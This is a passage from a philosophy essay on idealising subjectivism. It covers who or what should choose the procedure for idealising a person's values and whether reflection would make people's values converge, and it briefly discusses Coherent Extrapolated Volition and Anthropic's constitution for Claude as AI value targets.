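If your reflective self knows that your partner is allergic to the present, ignoring the advice not to buy it is a mistake on almost any view. But in this example, your reflective self may know nothing relevant about your partner that you don't. It has just stopped giving your partner special importance. If there is no limit to how far idealisation can change you, idealising subjectivism implies that buying the present is a mistake relative to you. A subjectivist could avoid this by saying that your idealisation has to preserve your love for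 your partner. This seems reasonable, since the length of a procedure isn't enough reason to trust it when it removes one of the things you care about most.

People also ignore advice because they don't understand it. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine trying to convince a Sumerian priest in 2500 BCE that online privacy matters. An argument that would persuade him if he had a much better brain and millions of years to reflect probably wouldn't persuade him in an afternoon. He wouldn't be unreasonable to remain unconvinced, but his failure to understand the argument isn't evidence that it's bad. The same goes for Joe and the mirrors.

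Joe could look for indirect evidence. If galaxy Joe had always been right about things that Joe could check, Joe should believe him about how the machines work and what they compute. But a good record on facts doesn't show that Joe should share his values. Perhaps there could be a chain of 100 Joes leading up to galaxy Joe, each only slightly cleverer than the one before and able to explain himself to him. The present Joe would understand only the next one, who would tell him that the one after that seemed sensible, and so on. This would give Joe some evidence, since a brainwashed Joe might be unable to explain himself to the one before. But it is the stepwise rule again, because each Joe can vouch only for the next step.

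The slave-owner can defend himself in much the same way as the person buying the present. He can say that his abolitionist self is a stranger who no longer cares about his family's way of life, and that his idealisation has to preserve that concern. If he relies on false beliefs about the people he enslaves, a subjectivist can say he is making a mistake. If he knows all the facts and still refuses to follow his abolitionist self, whether he is making a mistake relative to his own values depends on whether his idealisation includes the limit he wants. Other people can condemn him and free his slaves in either case.

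## Who or what decides how the idealising is done?

Suppose a slave-owner wants his idealisation to stop before it turns him into an abolitionist. An idealising subjectivist can't settle whether it should stop there by asking which values are correct, so she needs another way to choose a procedure. Carlsmith considers three possibilities: one procedure is right for everyone, whatever they think of it; the right procedure for each person is the one they favour now; or it is the one they would favour after idealisation.

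These answers can lead to different values. If full information is the right procedure for everyone, Joan's idealised self reads the novel and becomes an egoist. If the right procedure is the one Joan favours now, and she would rather protect her altruism, her idealised self doesn't read it. If the right procedure is the one her idealised self would favour, the result depends on which idealised self we ask, since egoist Joan would recommend the novel and altruist Joan wouldn't.

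It is easy to talk about idealised values without making this choice. *Better Futures* (MacAskill 2025) suggests that antirealists can understand the "correct" moral view as the preferences they would have "given some ideal reflective process". This works well enough for most of what the paper discusses, but the slave-owner could accept it and still insist on a process with a limit.

### A procedure that is right for everyone

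Smith, Lewis and Johnston (1989), in *Dispositional Theories of Value*, all explain value by how people would respond under suitable conditions, but they disagree about which conditions are suitable. Michael Smith sets demanding conditions. He thinks an act is right if the agent would want to do it after deliberating by valid principles of reason. One such principle is that if an end is desirable, so are the means to it. His example of a moral principle is that if someone is in pain and you can relieve it, doing so is desirable unless something outweighs it. If this principle is valid, a person who knows he could relieve a stranger's pain and has no desire to do so is irrational, much like someone who wants to catch a train but sees no point in going to the station. Everyone's idealised self, including a slave-owner's, would then care about other people's pain.

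Smith wants principles like this because of a worry about disapproval. People who grew up in Leningrad love Leningrad, and people who grew up in Berlin love Berlin. It would be absurd for a Leningrader to disapprove of a Berliner for loving Berlin, because the Berliner isn't making a mistake. Suppose one person cares about justice, another cares only about himself, and their upbringings explain the difference in the same way. Smith thinks the person who cares about justice can still dislike the other, but can't disapprove of him.

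He doesn't prove that any moral principle of this kind is valid. He accepts that if none is, every judgement that an act is right is strictly speaking false, though people might then revise the idea of rightness and settle for one that is relative to each person. Smith (2009) later describes the ideal condition as one in which nobody could criticise the person "from the point of view of reason". This gives everyone the same values only if people can be unreasonable in ways other than getting facts wrong and planning badly. According to *Analytical Dispositionalism and Practical Reason*, much of the appeal of these theories is that facts about how people would respond are supposed to be metaphysically unmysterious. A subjectivist who finds it hard to believe in facts about what is worth wanting will probably have the same difficulty with facts about what reason requires everyone to want.

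David Lewis asks for much less. Nolan (2021), in *What Would Lewis Do?*, explains that Lewis thinks people value something when they desire to desire it, and that a thing is valuable if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions of imaginative acquaintance. This definition of valuing settles Harriet's conflict in advance, since she doesn't desire to desire her co-worker's suffering, but someone who trusts first-order desires more would want a different definition. Lewis's theory also doesn't guarantee a single answer for everyone, because "we" could be a large community or, if nobody else shares the speaker's dispositions, only the speaker. Lewis denies that other things would have been valuable if we had been differently disposed, but he admits in *Dispositional theories of value* (Lewis, 1999) that his theory "comes too close for comfort" to implying it.

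Mark Johnston's condition for something to be a value is that substantive reason supports valuing it. That sounds right, but it doesn't help someone who hoped to use a procedure to find out what reason supports.

Carlsmith discusses another candidate, which came up in a conversation with Nick Beckstead. People could apply to ethics whatever standards of reasoning have worked in subjects where there is a truth to find, such as physics and mathematics. If simple theories have done well in physics, Giovanni should prefer simple ethical principles. This has the same problem as defending simplicity as a sign of truth, because on a subjectivist view there are no correct answers about value until someone has chosen the procedure. Giovanni could sensibly use one set of standards to predict eclipses and another to decide what he owes to children.

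Other idealisers would leave the decision to a group. Joan could have many copies of herself debate, bet and vote, or set up a moral parliament in which delegates represent the views she is torn between. After hearing every argument, 100 delegates might still disagree about whether she should devote herself to strangers, her family or herself.

| Delegates | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
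|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | Strangers | Family | Herself |
| 35 | Herself | Family | Strangers |
| 25 | Family | Herself | Strangers |

If the parliament counts only first choices, it tells Joan to devote herself to strangers. If it drops the least popular option and votes again, family is eliminated, its 25 supporters switch to Joan herself, and that option beats strangers by 60 votes to 40. If it compares the options two at a time, family wins, beating strangers by 60 to 40 and Joan herself by 65 to 35. Advocates of these schemes rarely specify the voting rules, and Carlsmith doubts that anyone could identify the best ones without relying on value judgements.

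Even if someone found an objectively correct procedure, we would still face MacAskill and Moorhouse's question in the Forethought essay of why a person should follow it if she doesn't endorse it and prefers another. For some parts of a procedure, the question has a good answer. Alfred wants to make an animal happy, and his trips to the park won't do that even if he refuses to find out what his puppy really is. His aim therefore gives him a reason to learn the truth, whether or not he cares about truth in general. The same goes for arithmetic and for noticing that a plan can't work. But nothing in Joan's aims gives her a reason to read a book that would replace them, so telling her that the correct procedure includes reading it is unlikely to persuade her.

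### The procedure a person favours now

A subjectivist can avoid the question by letting each person use the procedure she already favours. If someone asks why Joan's idealisation gives so much weight to her intuitions, or relies on what she thinks when she is calm, the answer is that she trusts her judgement more when it is formed that way. This fits subjectivism better than applying one procedure to everyone.

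People can be as confused about procedures as about anything else. Joan, for example, wants both to read widely and to protect her altruism. Telling her to resolve this by whichever procedure she favours doesn't help, because her conflict is about which procedure to favour.

Perhaps she is less confused than she seems. Some idealisers think of a person as already running a long computation that works out her values. On this view, she is ignorant of her values only in the way that someone halfway through a sum is ignorant of the total. Carlsmith doubts that most people have such a plan for working out their values, even implicitly. Suppose Bob would choose one voting system for his moral parliament after a good breakfast and a different one after a bad breakfast. Asking him which choice was his real plan and which was a slip might not settle the matter, because his answer might also depend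 on breakfast. There are facts about what he would do in each situation, but turning them into one plan takes a good deal of interpretation.

This is a strong objection to the idea that people's present views specify a complete procedure, but a weaker one if those views only have to rule some procedures out. Hardly anyone, whatever her passing circumstances, wants a drunk or misinformed version of herself to settle her values.

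Even a person's settled views about procedure may not deserve to decide how the idealising is done. Suppose Giovanni favours a procedure because he thinks consistency is very important, but it would remove his conviction that he owes more to his own children than to strangers. Both attitudes are his, and Carlsmith's doubt about letting Harriet's meta-preference win applies here too. More is at stake in Giovanni's case, because his view about procedure would govern everything else he values. A defender could reply that this view is at least about how to settle conflicts, while his conviction about his children isn't. That makes the view relevant, but doesn't show that it should always override his other attitudes.

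Giovanni might also take the threat to his conviction as evidence that he has chosen the wrong procedure. People often reason like this, and Carlsmith thinks they are entitled to. He describes it as a kind of higher-level reflective equilibrium, in which a person judges ways of reflecting partly by how they would affect what she cares about. But if the procedure Giovanni favours now is correct by definition, he can't be mistaken about it, and he has to give up the conviction.

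The same rule would protect people who favour very bad procedures. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect that some people will want to act only on reflection that can't depart from certain starting beliefs, such as environmentalism or a particular religion. They compare these people to politicians, who usually pick advisers with the same worldview and ask how to carry it out, not whether it is mistaken. If present views decide, these people's idealised selves keep their starting beliefs, and the slave-owner gets his limit. It also follows that a man who is happy to look at a pattern of whirling pixels that will rewrite his values has chosen correctly.

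A subjectivist can make this more plausible by correcting people's factual mistakes about procedures. If the man believes the pixels are harmless, he doesn't favour what they would actually do to him. Telling him the truth serves what he already wants from a procedure, just as telling Alfred about the robot serves what Alfred wants for his puppy. This is the most defensible form of the option, but it gives no grounds for objecting to a man who knows exactly what the pixels would do and is still willing to look.

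### The procedure an idealised self would favour

Many people would want to tell this man that he wouldn't choose the pixels if he were wiser. They would be appealing to the procedure his idealised self would favour, which raises the question of how to idealise him. If the answer is "in the way his idealised self would favour", the same question comes up again, and repeating the answer won't settle it.

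A subjectivist could try to avoid the circularity by requiring only that a procedure produce someone who approves of it. Suppose Joan is considering four procedures.

| Procedure | What Joan becomes | What she would then favour |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid books that would destroy her altruism | An altruist | Avoiding such books |
| Read everything | An egoist | Reading everything |
| Study the replies to egoism for ten years before deciding about the novel | An altruist who thinks it cowardly to avoid any book | Reading everything |
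| Let a hypnotist choose her values | Whatever the hypnotist wants | Letting the hypnotist choose |

Three of the four procedures pass this test, and they lead to different values. The only one that fails is arguably the most careful.

Passing the test means little, because people usually approve of whatever gave them their values, as egoist Joan approves of the novel. As Carlsmith points out, someone who could brainwash you into maximising paperclips could probably also make you believe the brainwashing had shown you the truth. Passing would mean more if people's views about procedures had nothing to do with how they came to hold their values. With a hundred procedures on offer, Joan would then have a one in a hundred chance of favouring the one she had just been through.

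Joan could give her present self more control by starting with the procedure she favours now, letting the resulting self revise it, and continuing until the revisions stop. This is an improvement because the hypnotist can then affect the result only if something she already trusts leads her to him. But the result depends on which procedure she starts with. She stays an altruist if she starts by avoiding dangerous books, but if she starts with ten years of study, she goes on to read everything and becomes an egoist. The revisions may also never stop. She might spend years alone and decide that solitude had distorted her judgement, then spend years with friends and decide that she needed to be alone.

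An idealiser could also keep the same procedure and add more checks. Carlsmith imagines ten copies of himself thinking for a thousand years, taking only steps that another ten copies would endorse after thinking about each one for a thousand years. He then asks why not use a hundred copies, or a billion years, or another layer of copies to check the checkers. He pictures the copies unable to move until their supervisors arrive, and those supervisors have supervisors too.

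Suppose Joe's reasoning has 100 steps, and it takes another 100 steps to check each one. Checking all his reasoning takes 10,000 steps, checking the checks takes a million, and the next round takes 100 million. In real life, Joe would stop when further checks weren't worth the effort. But imaginary checks take no effort, so he can always describe a procedure with one more round.

This wouldn't matter much if Joe were checking arithmetic. If each round caught 90% of the remaining errors, only 0.1% would be left after three rounds, and with more rounds he could get as close to a perfect result as he liked. This works because there is a fact about which sums are wrong. But when the copies check whether he should have preferred the mirrors to the puppies, they can only judge by their own evaluative attitudes. Copies with different attitudes could reverse the verdict in the next round, and the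 round after that could restore it. Extra rounds will still remove mistakes in logic, but there is no fixed set of evaluative errors for them to eliminate.

Joe's verdict might stop changing after a while, in which case it wouldn't matter exactly where he stopped. But idealising subjectivism doesn't ensure this. If the verdict keeps changing, Joe has to choose a stopping point himself, without a further standard that makes it the right one.

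### Standards that come with valuing

Constructivists end the regress differently. They think a person doesn't need to choose or justify certain standards, because she couldn't value anything, or act at all, without being subject to them.

Suppose Ines says she has an overriding reason to be in Lisbon tonight but no reason to fly there, while fully aware that flying is the only way to get there. Sharon Street, in *Constructivism about Reasons* (2008), argues that someone like this doesn't really judge that she has an overriding reason to be there, because part of making that judgement is seeing some reason to take the necessary means. On Street's view, a person's reasons are whatever follows from her own values and the facts, by standards that belong to valuing itself, so nobody has to pick these standards from a list of procedures. *The Primacy of the Passions* defends a related idea, that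 the order reflection gives to our desires constitutes value, so that things are ultimately valuable because "we (at our best) desire them". But someone still has to say what our best is.

Christine Korsgaard thinks much more follows from being an agent. In *The Sources of Normativity* (1996), her argument runs roughly as follows.

1. People can step back from their desires and ask whether to act on them, so they need reasons.
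2. They get these reasons from their practical identities, which are descriptions under which they value themselves, such as being a parent, a doctor or a citizen.
3. A person can give up any particular identity, but she needs to have some, because without them she would have no reason to do anything.
4. She needs them because she is human, that is, a reflective creature who needs reasons. So in treating her identities as sources of reasons, she is already valuing her own humanity.
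5. If she values humanity in herself, she has to value it in other people.

If this argument works, no correct idealisation could leave the slave-owner content to own people, however coherent his other values were. The argument would also rule out the person who wants to maximise suffering. Its last step is the weakest, because Egoist Joan can agree that her humanity gives her reasons, and that other people's humanity gives them reasons in the same way, without agreeing that their humanity gives her any. Korsgaard replies that reasons are essentially public, as the meanings of words are, so Joan's reasons can't be reasons only for her. But people can fully understand someone else's reason without sharing it, as opponents in a chess game do.

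Enoch makes a more general objection in *Agency, Shmagency* (2006). He imagines a "shmagent", who does something very like acting but isn't subject to the standards that supposedly come with agency. If someone tells Enoch that he must follow those standards to count as an agent, he can ask why he should be an agent and not a shmagent. Luca Ferrero answered in 2009 that anyone who asks for a reason to be an agent is already deliberating, and so is already an agent. His reply is convincing for very basic standards, such as seeing some reason to take the means to your ends, because it is hard to imagine deliberating without them. It is less convincing for valuing everyone's humanity, since egoists seem to deliberate without doing that.

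The standards that are hardest to escape leave most of the free parameters open. Perhaps Francene can't judge one city the best overall while clearly seeing that her preferences go round in a circle. She would then have to give something up, but any of the three consistent rankings would leave her just as much a valuer. Street suggests that when a person's values conflict, the one that is most deeply her own should win, which depends on how strongly she holds it and how central it is to the rest of what she values. This favours overriding Francene's weakest preference, unless that preference is also the most central. In that case she would need to know how to weigh strength against centrality, and she can't work this out merely from the fact that she values things.

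Following Savage's sure-thing principle can't be part of what it is to value something, because some people read the case for the principle and still make choices that violate it, and they obviously still value things.

The other parameters are no easier to fix in this way. Giovanni and Singer give different weights to intuitions and simplicity, but both are valuers. So is Joan, whether or not she reads the novel. Street's standards require the slave-owner to accept what his own values imply once he has the facts right, which might take him far from where he started. But if his values are consistent at that point, the standards don't require him to change them further. Street accepts results like this, including that a perfectly coherent Caligula who cared only about torturing people would have reason to torture them.

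Korsgaard's stronger standard would settle more, because it would limit the conclusions reflection could reach. But Ines would respect everyone's humanity whether she went to Lisbon or stayed with her father, so even this standard wouldn't determine what she should do.

### Two texts that had to choose

Philosophers can leave the procedure vague, but people who want to use one to guide an AI system have to specify it. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky considered what a very powerful AI should aim for. He proposed that it should predict what people would want after a kind of idealisation, which he called extrapolation, and look for wishes that cohere. According to the formula quoted in LessWrong's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, this means what we would want if we had more knowledge, could think faster, "were more the people we wished we were"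 and had grown up farther together.

Yudkowsky's proposal combines two of Carlsmith's options. The AI would apply some improvements to everybody, namely knowing more and thinking faster, while being "more the people we wished we were" depends on what each person wishes. Yudkowsky also wanted the AI to extrapolate people's wishes "as we wish that extrapolated", so their attitudes would also help determine the procedure itself.

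The formula doesn't specify whether to use the wishes we have about ourselves now or the ones we would have if we knew more. Suppose Joan wishes she were more ambitious, but would stop wishing it if she knew what ambition had done to people like her. If the AI applies her wish first, she becomes more ambitious, and may still want to be so after learning what happened to them. If the AI informs her first, she loses the wish and never becomes more ambitious.

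Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later exposition, describes how extrapolation might change one person's wishes. Someone who wants revenge on the Capulets might drop the idea after a long talk about what revenge does to civilisations. Someone who wants to outlaw green shoes, supposedly out of kindness, might change his mind if a printout of his emotions showed a lot of bitterness towards people who wear them. The exposition lists the main directions of extrapolation: knowing more, considering more arguments, and having more self-knowledge and self-control. It adds that self-control raises the question of which parts of a person should control the others.

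Yudkowsky didn't expect programmers to get the procedure exactly right. He called their version the initial dynamic, and the people it extrapolated could decide to replace it. This resembles Joan's plan to keep revising her procedure until she is satisfied, and it has the same weakness, because the first version influences who does the revising. He also discussed a "Last Judge", a person who would look at the predicted outcome and could veto it but not alter it. The final check would then be made by an actual person, whose judgement nobody else would check.

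Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026) describes the values and behaviour the company wants its Claude AI models to have. Amanda Askell wrote most of it, and Carlsmith wrote significant parts. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues use "good values" to mean genuine care and ethical motivation, together with the practical wisdom to apply them well, rather than "a fixed set of 'correct' values". They don't commit to a metaethical theory. They use words like "good" in their ordinary sense, with whatever status the true metaethics gives them, and allow that ethics may depend on people's attitudes or be indeterminate.

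Anthropic expects ethics to develop through reflection, and doesn't want Claude's ethics to be limited by Anthropic's own mistakes or those of its time. But as a strong default, it wants Claude's values, and the ways Claude grows and reflects, to be ones that deep strands of the human ethical tradition would recognise and endorse. Claude may reach unusual conclusions when discussing ethics, but its actions should keep to basic values that most people share, such as opposition to murder and support for fairness. If its reasoning seriously conflicts with these values, Claude should take that as a strong sign that the reasoning has gone wrong, however convincing each step seems.

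Askell and colleagues also want Claude to be broadly safe, which means not undermining appropriate human oversight of AI during the current period. They want this priority to be independent of Claude's other ethical reasoning, but it doesn't require Claude to agree with anyone about what is good. They hope Claude will reach a reflective equilibrium in which it endorses the values they describe. But because Anthropic trains Claude on the constitution, they don't treat Claude's endorsement as strong evidence that they have got things right.

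## Would different people end up with the same values?

If nearly everyone's reflection ended in the same place, it would matter much less who chooses the procedure. In their Forethought essay, MacAskill and Moorhouse report that a surprising number of people who read their drafts expected roughly this kind of convergence. On this view, even a global dictator would have a good chance of working out what makes the future valuable, coming to care about it and bringing it about.

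MacAskill and Moorhouse think what they call widespread, accurate and motivational convergence is unlikely. It would require most people with power, under reasonably good conditions, to reach an accurate view of what makes the future good and to care enough to act on it. Conditions are reasonably good if nothing, such as extinction or an irreversible early decision, has already ruled out a very good future. Agreement alone isn't enough, because a whole society could agree on a mistaken view, or people could correctly agree that they should give more to charity and still not do it.

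People would also need a particular kind of motivation. Suppose Alice helps the poor because she believes this is the best thing she can do. If she would switch after learning that something else was better, philosophers say that she wants to do good *de dicto*, which means that she wants to do what is best, whatever that turns out to be. If she would carry on helping the poor anyway, she has little reason to follow her reflection when it leads away from what she already cares about.

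For a realist, people converge accurately if they come to believe the moral facts. A subjectivist has to say whose values count as accurate. For example, people converge accurately relative to Joan if they come to want what her idealised self would want. If everyone else agreed with each other and disagreed with her, they would have converged accurately relative to themselves but not relative to her.

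### Agreement and progress so far

People with very different worldviews already agree that health, wealth and freedom are good. Some of their remaining disputes are about facts. For example, two people may disagree about legalising euthanasia only because they expect it to have different consequences.

MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that health and wealth are useful for almost any goal. People who value only pleasure and people who value getting what they want can both support building hospitals. They will disagree more once everyone is healthy and rich and they have to decide what to do with that health and wealth. A life designed for maximum pleasure might turn into undifferentiated bliss with hardly any preferences left, and someone who values satisfying preferences might see little value in it.

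People also agree because they are penalised for being different. In the nineteenth century, the US government put intense pressure on the Mormon Church to give up polygamy. In 1890 the church's president, Wilford Woodruff, said he had received a revelation that it should do so, and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice. Their disapproval may be sincere, but it isn't good evidence of what they would have concluded without that pressure.

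Most people also haven't reflected much. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare them to walkers who set out from the same spot. The walkers are bound to be close together after ten metres, but they may be far apart after 100 miles.

Moral progress might seem better evidence. Over the last few centuries, many societies have abolished slavery, given women more rights and become democracies. Michael Huemer argues that this convergence on liberal values across cultures is evidence for moral realism. Nathan Cofnas replies that self-interest and its long-term effects explain the trend better, and that these don't track moral truth. Arvan (2021) objects in *From Rational Self-Interest to Liberalism* that if morality itself rests on rational self-interest, people who pursue their interests intelligently could be finding out what is right.

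A subjectivist doesn't have to take a side in this dispute, but she needs to know whether the cause of the trend would persist through a very long period of reflection. MacAskill and Moorhouse give several possible explanations of the trend that suggest it wouldn't. Liberal values may have spread by luck, and the world might now be less individualistic if China had industrialised first. Liberal values may suit industrial economies, in which case they could lose their advantage once human labour has no economic value. Or countries may have adopted similar values to make trade easier and war less likely.

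Even if past progress had a reliable cause, that cause might not solve the remaining problems. Many oppressed groups won their rights by protesting, striking and persuading people. Chickens can't do this, and neither can people who will exist only if someone decides to create them. Engineers might also design digital minds that never complain.

People can also dispute whether there has been progress overall. Someone who accepts the total view in population ethics could regard the move to smaller families as an enormous loss. MacAskill and Moorhouse say that if the US fertility rate had never dropped below four children per woman, more than a billion people would now live there. Few people today see the smaller population as a moral failure, partly because few hold the total view.

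### Why antirealists shouldn't expect agreement

The main argument of the essay concerns what happens if there are no independent moral facts. It runs roughly as follows.

1. If antirealism is true, people who reflect have no independent moral facts to discover, so such facts can't bring them together.
2. If the best outcome for each person is the one she prefers now, people clearly disagree. For a start, everyone cares more about not starving herself than about strangers not starving.
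3. If it is the one her idealised self would prefer, people agree only if their idealisation procedures lead to the same values.
4. A single correct procedure might ensure this, but people who doubt that there are objective values have little reason to believe in an objectively correct procedure.
5. If everyone instead uses the procedure she favours, people will start from different attitudes and make many choices that facts and consistency don't settle.
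6. It would therefore be a remarkable coincidence if most people ended up with the same values.

The fifth step covers free parameters in the procedure, such as how much weight to give intuitions and how far to let reflection go, as well as free parameters in ethics itself. Suppose Joan and Giovanni both become classical utilitarians, who think the best future has the greatest balance of pleasure over suffering. They would still have to agree on what pleasure is, which brains or machines produce it most efficiently, and which possible experiences are best.

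In a footnote, MacAskill and Moorhouse quote Derek Parfit's remark that satisfying a thirst, listening to music, solving a problem and knowing that your child is happy have no distinctive quality in common. If Joan values serenity most and Giovanni values excitement most, each will want to fill the galaxies with experiences that the other finds second-rate, even if both are well informed and consistent.

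People who agree on a procedure for reflection could still end up with different values. Joan and Giovanni could reflect in exactly the same way and still prefer different experiences because they started with different tastes. They could also start with the same tastes and reach different values because Giovanni cares more about simplicity, so he might settle on one ideal experience while Joan keeps a dozen.

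Different people might end up with the same values because their minds already share a standard. Pain repels people and pleasure attracts them, so everyone could agree to create whatever states are most attractive. MacAskill and Moorhouse find this idea interesting, but they note that people also value experiences that don't attract them in this way, such as those outside their comfort zone. Addicts can intensely desire an experience without thinking it valuable.

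Correcting mistakes is still useful. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect advanced AI to help people remove factual errors and obvious slips in reasoning, which could end many disputes that look moral. AI could also let each person run billions of simulated reflections from different starting points. But if Joan and Giovanni disagree without making any mistakes, better AI advisers will only help them see exactly where they disagree.

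MacAskill and Moorhouse think people are more likely to converge on the same values if moral realism is true, but that convergence is far from guaranteed. The correct moral view would probably seem weird and even alien to most people. If moral beliefs always motivate action, people may avoid learning demanding moral truths, much as they avoid lectures about giving to charity. Otherwise, they may accept those truths and do nothing about them.

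### How much agreement is enough?

Joan and Giovanni's disagreement might not matter if each of them thought the other's ideal future was nearly as good as their own. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), the previous essay in the series, argues that it probably would, because most plausible moral views count only a narrow range of futures as close to the best.

The essay defines a best feasible future as one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. A near-best future, or eutopia, has at least 90% of that value, and a mostly-great future has at least 50%. The essay measures value by preferences between gambles, so a future is worth less than half as much as eutopia if you would rather take a 50–50 gamble between eutopia and near-term extinction than have that future for certain.

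The claim is quite hard to believe, because if a future that seems wonderful is worth less than half of eutopia, you should turn it down for a gamble with a 60% chance of eutopia and a 40% chance of extinction. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that their view isn't intuitively obvious, but they think it is probably right.

In one proposed "common-sense utopia", a hundred billion people are happy, free and at peace, and nature flourishes. On the total view, this may be only a tiny fraction of what humanity could achieve, because a galaxy full of happy people could be billions of times better than a future confined to our solar system. On some environmentalist views, settling the galaxy would be a catastrophe. If only conscious experience matters, rich lives of friendship and achievement waste resources that could have supported machines in a state of bliss, but a future full of such machines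 may lack almost everything of value if friendship and knowledge matter for their own sake.

MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest thinking of a future's value as the product of many factors. If there are ten factors and a future scores 0.9 on each, it has only about 35% of the possible value (0.9¹⁰), which is too little to count as mostly great. Averaging the scores would give 90%.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the value of the future depends on ten independent questions, and that after reflection any two people agree on each with probability 0.8. They then agree on all ten with probability 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. How much this matters depends on how much value each disagreement removes. If each one multiplies the value you place on the other person's ideal future by r, that future is worth, on average, (0.8 + 0.2r)¹⁰ times as much to you as your own ideal.

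| Value left after each disagreement (r) | Average value of the other person's ideal future |
|---|---|
| 90% | 82% |
| 50% | 35% |
| 10% | 14% |

The two people agree equally often in every row, but each would be fairly happy for the other to decide if they are tolerant, and would lose most of what she cares about if they are fussy. Similarly, 68% of pairs would agree enough if eight of the ten questions were sufficient, compared with 11% if they had to agree on all ten.

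The calculation also assumes that the questions are independent, which they probably aren't. Someone who decides that only conscious experience matters has also answered questions about friendship, knowledge and untouched nature. Suppose half of all pairs are like-minded and agree on each question with probability 0.98, while the other half agree with probability 0.62. The average is still 0.8, but about 41% of pairs agree on all ten questions. If one underlying question settled all ten, the figure would be 80%. These connections increase agreement more on the big questions than on details such as the exact rate at which extra happiness loses value, which a general outlook is less likely to settle.

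In a larger group, a sizeable bloc can share the same values even if two people chosen at random rarely do. Suppose each question has two possible answers and about 89% of people choose the more popular one. Any two people then agree on each question with probability 0.8, as before, but 30% of people choose the popular answer to all ten questions. That falls short of widespread convergence, but it is far from everyone having a different ideal.

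The strongest reason to doubt the narrow target is that many people seem to be easygoing. MacAskill and Moorhouse consider someone who thinks the future is about as good as it can be as long as her friends and family live good lives and nothing terrible happens. She doesn't need other people to share her values. They reply that anyone reading their essay probably doesn't hold this view, but idealising subjectivism also applies to people who would never read it. They also think that most people today probably don't have preferences precise enough to assign amounts of value to futures, and they leave imprecise preferences out of the discussion. Their argument therefore works best for people whose idealised selves would have precise and ambitious preferences, and it is hard to know how many would.

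A different criticism follows from the Cosmos Institute's point that people discover what is worth wanting by trying different ways of life. If so, a society in which everyone reached the same view early might have stopped learning too soon. This is a good reason not to hurry towards agreement, but people who have tried many ways of life may still want incompatible things for the same galaxy, and experimenting for longer won't necessarily make them agree.

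### The case for convergence

Michael Smith is more optimistic about agreement. On Baumgaertner and Lassiter's reading in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium* (2023), he seems to hold that moral realism is true only if rational inquirers would converge on a common moral view. On his account, claims about what people have reason to do presuppose that fully rational people would want the same things done in the same circumstances. In *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence*, Hassan examines the closely related claim that realism is false if there are fundamental moral disagreements, meaning ones that would persist even if everyone involved were rational, open to new evidence and fully informed about the non-moral facts.

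In *The Moral Problem*, Smith argues that we have some reason to expect convergence, because moral arguments have often led people to agree, as they eventually did about slavery. He thinks that remaining disagreements are often due to someone not reflecting properly or deferring to an authority. This does count against the view that moral argument never produces agreement. But it relies on the same history as the argument from moral progress, so it has the same weakness. People may have turned against slavery partly because of economic change and outside pressure. Even if the arguments won on their merits, people who agree that slavery is wrong can still disagree about what to do with a galaxy.

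Shared psychology is another reason for optimism. Almost everyone hates severe pain, loves particular people and resents unfair treatment, and these attitudes would probably survive most reflection procedures. They might be enough for people to agree on something like the common-sense utopia, but MacAskill and Moorhouse think they are far too weak to make people choose the same future from an astronomical number of possibilities. People may also become less alike if technology lets them redesign their minds. How convincing this argument is depends on the previous one, because shared psychology could easily be enough to lead people to a large target but not a small one.

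Some arguments may also be better than others, in which case reflection wouldn't be a random walk. Suppose two people start at the same point and each take 10,000 steps of one unit, forwards or backwards at random. They typically end up about 100 units from where they started and 141 units from each other. If good arguments also pull each of them 1% of the way towards a common view at every step, they typically end up only about 7 units from that view and 10 units from each other, however far apart they started.

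So even a weak pull can keep people from drifting apart indefinitely. The pull doesn't have to come from independent moral facts. An argument that exposes an arbitrary distinction, like the one between Giovanni's two children, might appeal to nearly everyone because of how human beings think. MacAskill and Moorhouse move too quickly if they assume that antirealism leaves nothing to bring people's values together. But everyone has to be pulled towards the same view. If Giovanni finds simple theories persuasive and Joan doesn't, the same arguments could pull them in different directions. And a distance of 10 units might still be too much if the target is small.

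Some readers of the essay instead expected that, after reflecting, they would want other people to get what those people want, especially people similar to the readers' present selves. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that this would be a reason to expect convergence even if antirealism is true.

Suppose we can put Joan's and Ines's wants on a common scale. Joan gives a weight of w to what Ines would otherwise want and 1 − w to what she herself would otherwise want, and Ines does the same in reverse. The gap between their wants then shrinks to 1 − 2w times its original size. If each gives the other a weight of 0.2, 60% of the gap remains. If each gives the other as much weight as herself, they agree.

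MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that people's idealised preferences will be similar, because so much reflection will probably make everyone extraordinarily different from their present selves. They compare expecting similar preferences to a six-year-old's confidence that a classmate will be their best friend forever. The comparison is apt if you care about certain people because they are like you. It is weaker if you want people in general to get what they want, since that wish doesn't depend on anyone staying similar. But not everyone has that wish. Egoist Joan wouldn't give Ines any weight, and someone who does have the wish must still decide whether it extends to the slave-owner.

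Finally, people may become more altruistic as they get richer. Most people want only so much for themselves, so even a weak desire to do good could lead them to spend most of their money on it. MacAskill and Moorhouse think this argument has some force, but billionaires don't yet behave this way. They own about $16 trillion in total, so a 5% return would let them give away $800 billion a year without reducing their wealth. They give away about $50 billion, or 6% of that. Some selfish desires may also have no natural limit, such as the desire to own more galaxies than a rival, and generous people can still disagree about what is good.

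### What happens in simulations

Philosophers have also used computers to study whether people who reflect come to agree. In *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?*, Freivogel (2023) used the formal model of reflective equilibrium in which a person balances account, systematicity and faithfulness. He generated 13,000 random sets of arguments about seven sentences. For each set, two simulated people started from different random commitments, giving 26,000 cases. He focused on those who reached full equilibrium, where theory and commitments match exactly.

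About half of the simulated people, 13,621, could reach a full equilibrium. Of these, 77% could reach only one. The others could reach at least two from the same starting point, depending on how the model broke ties. In 2,444 pairs, each person had exactly one possible result, and in 648 of those pairs (27%) both people reached the same one.

The simulated people also became more compatible. Two people are compatible if their combined beliefs contain no contradiction, and the share of compatible pairs rose from 7% to 31%. Part of this increase comes only from people resolving contradictions in their own beliefs, since a person who contradicts herself counts as incompatible with everybody. Average similarity, measured separately on a scale from 0 to 1, rose more modestly, from 0.46 to 0.57.

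The results depended on the weights, especially the weight on systematicity.

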